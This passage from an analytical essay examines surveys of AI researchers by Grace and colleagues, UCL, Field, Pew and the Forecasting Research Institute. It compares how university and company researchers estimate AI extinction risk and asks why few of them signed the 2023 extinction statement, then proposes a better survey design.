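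The other panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), makes regular forecasts about AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, the panel had 76 computer scientists and 76 people from industry, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia. It also included economists and policy specialists. The institute made 408 comparisons between the groups' forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the groups' forecasts were very similar.

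Those forecasts covered topics such as AI's use at work and its electricity consumption, which have little bearing on extinction. A later round, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a more relevant question, about AI's overall impact on society. But the industry group combines lab employees with people from other companies, so comparing it with the computer scientists wouldn't isolate the views of lab employees.

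LEAP also shows how easily people can misread a survey answer. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after readers noticed a problem with a question about rapid AI progress. The institute had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, but the question involved predicting how the panel would judge the outcome.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, reports surveys of 1,013 US-based AI experts and of the public. Pew could adjust the public's answers to match the US population, but it had no equivalent figures for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted. Any difference between university and company experts in these data would therefore describe the people who answered, and might not hold for the two sectors as a whole.

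### Three percent or half?

A much larger survey seems to contradict the 2023 result. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues on that team analysed the answers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher. The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), uses the same survey, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

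O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 percent a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The figure fairly describes what researchers think about first, but because the question was about their biggest worry, it leaves out anyone for whom extinction is a smaller one, and it would have been zero if everyone had ranked extinction second.

The 2023 survey suggests that many researchers hold both worries. In it, 86 percent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 47 percent gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10 percent chance. If the random groups who got each question were alike, at least 33 percent of researchers must hold both views.

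Nonresponse is a bigger problem for the UCL survey. The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 percent, which includes only the responses the UCL team analysed. Dividing the number of people who finished by all the addresses emailed gives about 5 percent for the UCL survey and 13 percent for the 2023 survey.

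About 77 percent of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or government. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worried too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7 percent, against 4 percent at universities) or jobs (9 against 7) as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues don't give this comparison for existential risk. It would have been weak evidence anyway, because 3 percent of the respondents outside universities is only about 30 people.

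### A split based on 14 people

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did publish a comparison between academics and people in industry. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

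| Statement | Academics | Industry | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |

Industry researchers look slightly less worried than academics, but there were very few of them. Field's table doesn't give group sizes, but all nine industry averages are consistent with a group of 14 people, and the safety averages are consistent with a group of seven. With groups that small, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

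Putting safety researchers in their own column also affects the comparison. Someone working on safety at Anthropic would probably choose that label, which would remove one of the company employees most worried about AI from the industry column. Most of Field's safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge, so they can't represent the missing lab employees either.

### The surveys closest to the 2023 statements

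The surveys from 2022 and 2023 are better evidence about the signatories' contemporaries. In 2022, before either text appeared, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of those who responded, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, about 5 percent. Grace and colleagues summarise the result but do not break it down by employer.

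The 2023 survey has the most useful split. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. Besides the extinction question, they asked everyone to divide 100 percent between five possible long-term effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probabilities were:

| Long-term effect on humanity | University researchers | Company researchers |
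|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers were a little more hopeful about good outcomes, but their median estimate for the worst outcome was the same. People who work for AI companies therefore do not necessarily think extinction is less likely.

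The sectors could still disagree despite having equal medians, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. Suppose 45 percent of academics put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, 20 percent put it at 5 percent and 35 percent put it at 20 percent, while in industry the first and last shares are swapped. The median would be 5 percent in both sectors, but a larger share of people in industry would think extinction is fairly likely. A comparison of the share in each sector who answered 10 percent or more would reveal such a difference, but Grace and colleagues don't report one.

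Their results don't separate frontier labs from other companies either, so an engineer at a retailer who published one conference paper could be in the same group as a researcher at OpenAI.

### One comparison in full

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they agree with the extinction statement. The closest question comes from Grace and colleagues, who asked 1,321 randomly chosen respondents how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Forty-seven percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. These respondents would presumably want reducing that risk to be a global priority, so their share is a reasonable first estimate of agreement with the statement.

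The true figure could well be higher, because people who think extinction much less likely could still want to prioritize preventing it. In another part of the survey, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But AI safety research covers more than extinction, and some researchers who see a serious risk may not want to deal with it yet. More than half thought getting advanced AI to do what people really want was at least a very important problem, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

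The survey invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses. Even if all 310 AI scientists on the extinction statement were among those people, their signing rate would be only 1.7 percent:

| | Share of the researchers | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Put extinction or similar at 10 percent or more, if those who replied were typical | 47% | about 8,700 |
| Signed the extinction statement, at most | 1.7% | 310 |

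The number of researchers who apparently thought the danger serious was about 28 times the number who signed the statement. Nonresponse can't explain the whole gap. Even if nobody who ignored the survey put the chance at 10 percent or more, 47 percent of the 2,778 people who replied did. That is about 1,300 researchers, four times the number who could have signed.

The wording of the question might explain some of the gap. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Seeing examples of very unlikely events made people give much lower figures. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but they might also have given lower answers if the question had included an example such as the odds of a large asteroid strike. To match the signing rate, the share of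 researchers who answered 10 percent or more would have to fall from 47 percent to below 2 percent.

The remaining factors are the chance of hearing about the statement in time and the chance of then signing it. Among worried researchers, their product is about 3.6 percent. That could mean that one in ten heard about it in time and just over a third of those signed, or that all of them heard and only one in 28 signed.

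I can't tell these apart from the survey alone, but limited invitations probably explain more of the gap than fear of signing does.

CAIS chose whom to approach, and its list contains no students, although many people who publish conference papers are students. If half of the worried researchers were students with no real chance of being listed, the gap among the rest would be 14 to one.

Some worried researchers may also have disliked a public warning. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55 percent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher could privately put the risk at 10 percent and still not want to add to fears that seemed badly informed.

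In the same survey, 30 percent of respondents said that somewhat slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while only 5 percent chose much slower progress and 39 percent preferred faster progress. None of these answers exactly matches the six-month stop in the pause letter. But support for slowing down was clearly less common than concern about extinction, which fits the labs' much larger number of signatures on the extinction statement. The published results for this question are not split by employer.

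### What this means for the differences between sectors

The surveys suggest that people in companies were somewhat more optimistic about AI's benefits than people in universities, and more likely to think the public worried too much. They don't support the idea that university researchers feared extinction more than company researchers did in 2023.

For frontier labs, the surveys leave the main comparison unmeasured:

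| Survey | Universities and companies compared on extreme risks? | Frontier-lab employees |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Yes, with the same median | Not reported separately |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | No | Not reported separately |
| Field | Yes, but with about 14 people from industry | Not reported separately |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Sample chosen for its work on AI risk | 9 |
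| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts of progress only, in the first rounds | 20, including any at Nvidia |

All three labs had higher signing rates on the extinction statement than the conference authors, whose rate was at most 1.7 percent. No survey includes enough lab employees to show whether they were more worried than other researchers or just easier to reach and more willing to sign, let alone to compare Anthropic with Google DeepMind or Meta.

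*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that every participant from a frontier company had considered the possibility that AI systems could take over AI research, and that their companies discussed it regularly. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem. Someone who has already discussed such a danger at work may need less persuading to sign a statement, so lab employees could have signed more readily than academics even if they thought extinction no more likely.

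### A study that could settle it

A better study would survey random samples from universities, frontier labs and other companies soon after a new statement came out. An independent organisation would run it, keep the answers anonymous and compare people of similar seniority. It would ask everyone:

- whether they agreed with the exact text of the statement;
- how likely they thought extinction was, and whether they wanted AI development to slow down;
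- whether anyone had invited them to sign, or they had seen the statement while it was open;
- whether they had signed, and if not, why not.

The survey answers would provide all three numbers behind each sector's signing rate. About 400 replies from each sector would usually be enough to detect a difference between 40 and 50 percent agreement. Getting a random sample of lab employees would be harder, because the companies would have to provide staff lists. Drawing the sample from conference papers instead would miss people who don't publish.

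At Google DeepMind's signing rate of 2.6 percent, 400 replies would include only about ten signatories. The organisers could also survey everyone on the published list, and keep those answers separate when estimating what the whole sector thought.

The published list would also let the researchers check for nonresponse bias, a check most surveys lack. If 2.6 percent of a lab's staff had signed but 8 percent of the random sample's respondents said they had, signatories would be about three times too common among the replies. The researchers could then give signatories' answers less weight. This wouldn't correct for differences between the non-signatories who replied and those who didn't.

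Some employees might not trust a promise of anonymity, and a list experiment would protect them better. Half of the sample would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four plus "my employer should slow down". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.3, about 40 percent of employees would agree with the extra statement, and nobody would know which ones. But with 200 people in each half, the margin of error could be about 20 percentage points, so the method would need a much larger sample.

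Researchers could still try this for the 2023 letter and statement, but they would have to group people by where they worked that spring and rely on memories more than three years old. Someone who ignored an email from CAIS in May 2023 has probably forgotten it.
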